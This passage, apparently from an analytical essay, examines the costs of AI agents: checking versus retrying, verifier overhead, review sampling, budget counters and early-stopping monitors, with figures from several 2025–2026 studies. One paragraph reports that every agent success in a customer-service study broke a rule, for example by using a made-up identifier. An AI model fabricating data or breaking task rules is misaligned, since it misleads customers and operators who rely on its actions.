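The experiment used 25 runs for each setting, fault rates chosen by the researchers, and a blind agent told to ignore the state of the system, so the 72% doesn't estimate how often real agents repeat themselves. The comparison between parts of the remedy is more useful. In a separate test with moderate faults, an agent that retried blindly completed the task in about 58% of runs, one that checked first and retried if necessary in about 72%, and one that checked but never retried in about 80%. The gap between the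 last two may be chance, but checking clearly contributed more than retrying did.

Someone has to write such a check for each kind of action. Mansoor and colleagues point out that the check must cover everything the action should have done, since an invoice can exist and still lack its amount.

Many tasks have only one step that can't be undone, so an agent can safely retry the work before that step and then take it once. For example, an agent can rewrite an email ten times and check each draft, as long as it can't send anything until a draft has passed.

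### What it costs to check every action

Another way to prevent lasting mistakes is to have a model approve each action before it takes effect. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured the overhead of this approval step on airline and retail customer-service tasks. It compared an agent that acted directly with one that had a planner and a verifier, all running on the same model. The verifier could reject an action up to three times, after which the last proposal went ahead anyway.

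The additions multiplied token use by 2.0 to 2.8 and the number of model calls by 1.6 to 2.2. The planner accounts for part of this increase, so checking alone added less. For the $1 agent, the extra tokens would add $1 to $1.80 per attempt, which is minor next to a $50 review but large next to a free test.

With a checker that knew the rules, the larger model's success rate on airline tasks rose only from 22.7% to 23.3%, while tokens per run rose from about 32,500 to 90,100 and tokens per success from 143,000 to 387,000. Every one of these successes also broke a rule, for example by using an identifier the agent had made up. In every set-up, at most about 5% of runs reached the goal and followed every rule.

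Allowing more retries would hardly have helped. Fewer than 5% of rejections were followed by another in the same turn. In the 28 runs where the verifier rejected three proposals in a row, all three rejections had the same reason, and only one of those runs succeeded. Both models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and Sah and colleagues note that much larger models may recover better.

### Do long tasks become uneconomic?

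A back-of-the-envelope argument from February 2026 concludes that agents can't compete with people on long tasks that only a person can check. It makes these assumptions:

- The agent's computing costs $17.60 for each hour of human work in the task.
- A person costs $150 an hour.
- Reviewing an attempt takes 20% of the time that a person would need to do the task, so it costs $30 for each hour of work in the task.
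- The agent's 50% time horizon is five hours.
- A failed attempt leaves nothing useful behind, so the agent starts again.

If the agent completes a task of $t$ hours with probability $S(t)$, it is cheaper than a person when

$$\frac{(17.60+30)\,t}{S(t)} < 150\,t.$$

Task length matters only through its effect on the success rate, which has to be above 32%. Even if computing were free, the success rate would have to be above 20%, the share of a person's time that each review takes.

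Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so at some length a person must become the better choice. The outcome depends heavily on the assumptions, as these figures show for a 40-hour task that a person would do for $6,000.

| Assumptions | Average attempts | Computing only | Computing and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-hour horizon, constant failure rate | 256 | $180,000 | $487,000 |
| Five-hour horizon, falling failure rate | 11 | $7,900 | $21,300 |
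| Five-hour horizon, eight equal parts with a review after each | 2 per part | $1,400 | $3,800 |
| 40-hour horizon | 2 | $1,400 | $3,800 |

The first row uses Ord's original half-life model, and the second uses the Weibull formula with a shape parameter of 0.6, his typical value for agents. The falling failure rate cuts the cost by more than 95%, but the agent still costs more than three times as much as a person, and most of that cost is now review.

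Even the revised formula is an extrapolation. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly increased between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, then rose much more steeply for longer tasks. A formula in which every extra minute adds a risk of failure doesn't fit that plateau, so it may also be wrong about tasks that take weeks.

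The assumption that failed work is worthless matters just as much. In the third row, one failed part wastes five hours of work instead of 40. According to a later version of the argument, splitting a task makes things worse because each new agent starts in the early period when failures are most common. That is correct if nobody checks the parts until the end, since eight parts that each have an even chance of success will all succeed only 0.4% of the time. Checking each part as it is finished removes this problem. The original estimate, which includes the cost of handing work over, is that splitting a 24-hour task into four to eight parts would reduce the agent's cost from 4.3 times a person's to between one and two times.

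The five-hour horizon is also out of date. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months. With a 40-hour horizon, the agent does the week's work for less than two thirds of what a person would cost. If the failure rate is constant, the longest task the agent can do more cheaply than a person grows from about 8 hours to 66.

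But an operator can't assume that this horizon applies to work that is hard to check. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If an agent never succeeds at a kind of task, every review of its attempts is wasted, however long the agent's horizon on software tasks.

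The argument is also too optimistic in treating all tasks of the same length as equally hard, since retries cost more when difficulty varies. It is therefore most convincing for long tasks that can't be divided, that only a person can judge, and that the agent rarely completes successfully.

### Giving reviewers less to do

An operator can reduce the cost of review by having a program check whatever it can. Suppose the $1 agent writes market reports. Half of its reports have the right calculations, and half of those also make a sound argument, so 25% are good. If a program checks the calculations, then on average the agent still needs four attempts per success, but the reviewer reads only two of them. A good report then costs $104 instead of $204. A model critic can screen work in the same way, although any good report that it wrongly rejects adds to the cost.

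The rewrites of Bun and GitHub's runtime relied on such checks, but nobody tried either rewrite without them, so these projects don't show how much the checks saved.

Reviewing a random sample is cheaper still. If 60 randomly chosen results contain no faults, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all results are faulty. At $50 a review, this costs $3,000, or $3 per result for 1,000 results. But sampling only measures the error rate and leaves any faults in the other 940 results uncorrected, so it suits work where mistakes are cheap or easy to fix later. If 5% of results are faulty and a reviewer would catch every fault, reviewing every result is worthwhile once a fault costs more than $1,000.

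The sample has to be random, or at least cover each kind of work separately. *Done, But Still Working* (2026), a study of when coding agents should stop, warns that stopping an agent based on its own tests sends reviewers less thoroughly checked patches where those tests are weak. Such patches call for a larger sample. There is little evidence from practice. At the company that doubled its pull requests, the reversal rate held steady as human review became less common, but the company had not chosen the unreviewed changes at random.

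### Better tests or more attempts?

In the refund example, each attempt lost $3.50 because the checker passed 10% of wrong results. If better tests reduce that rate to 2%, each attempt gains $2.50. An agent that retries until the checker accepts a result then earns about $9.40 per task, enough to recover $10,000 spent on tests after roughly 1,060 tasks. Spending that money on more attempts with the original checker would have increased the losses.

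Tests are less worthwhile when a task needs doing only once, or when the checker is already good and the agent just needs a few more tries. Zhao and colleagues also found that tests don't always help.

The best direct evidence for spending on checks comes from Mansoor and colleagues, whose agent gained more from checking than from retrying. In Sah and colleagues' study, allowing more retries after a rejection would have had almost no effect on the agents' results, which is a reason to doubt the value of spending on retries instead. Neither study compared spending the same budget on better tests or on more attempts, which is the comparison an operator would want.

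### Showing the agent its remaining budget

Agents often manage a budget badly because they can't see how much is left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents a running count of the searches and page visits they had used and had left. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

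These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

| Limit on each tool | Running count shown? | Accuracy | Cost per question | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 uses | No | 10.3% | 5.2 cents | 50 cents |
| 100 uses | No | 12.6% | 9.9 cents | 79 cents |
| 10 uses | Yes | 12.8% | 6.8 cents | 53 cents |

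With the count, agents reached about the same accuracy with a tenth of the limit, at 31% lower cost. Raising the limit alone did little because the agents didn't use it. They made only about 14 of the 100 searches allowed on average, often because they believed that they had found the answer or were stuck. The count didn't give the lowest cost per correct answer, but its extra correct answers cost only about 64 cents each. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may manage a budget better without help.

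Recent evidence suggests that agents still budget their tokens poorly. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), many agents used up their 5 million tokens before submitting their work. Some did much better when the researchers removed the limit, but most still fell short, so poor budgeting was only part of the problem. Training may help agents budget better. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) uses a prompt that shows the agent how many tokens it has left after each step and has it state how many the next step will use.

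### Stopping a failing run early

Knowing the remaining budget is less useful if an agent can't tell that it is about to fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings, including bug fixing and a warehouse simulation. They then showed each model the first part of its own run and asked it to estimate how much more budget it would need or declare the task impossible.

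In all four settings, all five models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping whenever a model rated a task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

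Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and fails half the time, and early stopping halves the cost of failures but lowers the success rate by 3 percentage points. Early stopping then saves 25 cents per task, so it is worthwhile only if a success is worth less than about $8.30. It saves much more when reviews are expensive, because nobody has to review a run that has stopped. If it stops 60% of the failures before a $50 review, it saves at least another $15 per task and is worthwhile even if a success is worth $500.

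A separate monitor may be better at spotting failure than the agent itself:

- Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a small model on finished runs and their test results. It reduced the cost per success by 4.5% on SWE-bench Verified while keeping 99% of the successful runs, and by up to 31% on a more expensive set of tasks from SWE-bench Pro. With a different small model as the monitor, the saving reached 48%.
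- *Doomed from the Start* (2026) predicts failure from a model's internal activity, beginning with the first round. In its best case, a text-based crafting game, it cut the tokens generated by 60% with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs, and by 45% with a target of 95%. It needs access to the inside of the model, which customers of a commercial provider usually don't have.

A monitor can predict failure well and still be useless for deciding whether to restart. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) points out that it may have learned only which tasks are hard. Restarting a hard task doesn't make it easier, and an operator who wants to avoid hard tasks could filter them out before the agent starts. Restarting makes sense only if the monitor can tell a bad attempt from a good one at the same task.

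Stopping a run early can also destroy useful work. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) therefore keeps the agent's edits when it stops a run, and the next attempt builds on them. It cites an earlier analysis in which 55% of failed runs had stayed close to an approach known to work. False alarms can still waste more than the monitor saves, because they stop runs that would have succeeded. If the agent has already created a customer record or sent a payment, stopping it halfway leaves somebody else to finish or undo the job.
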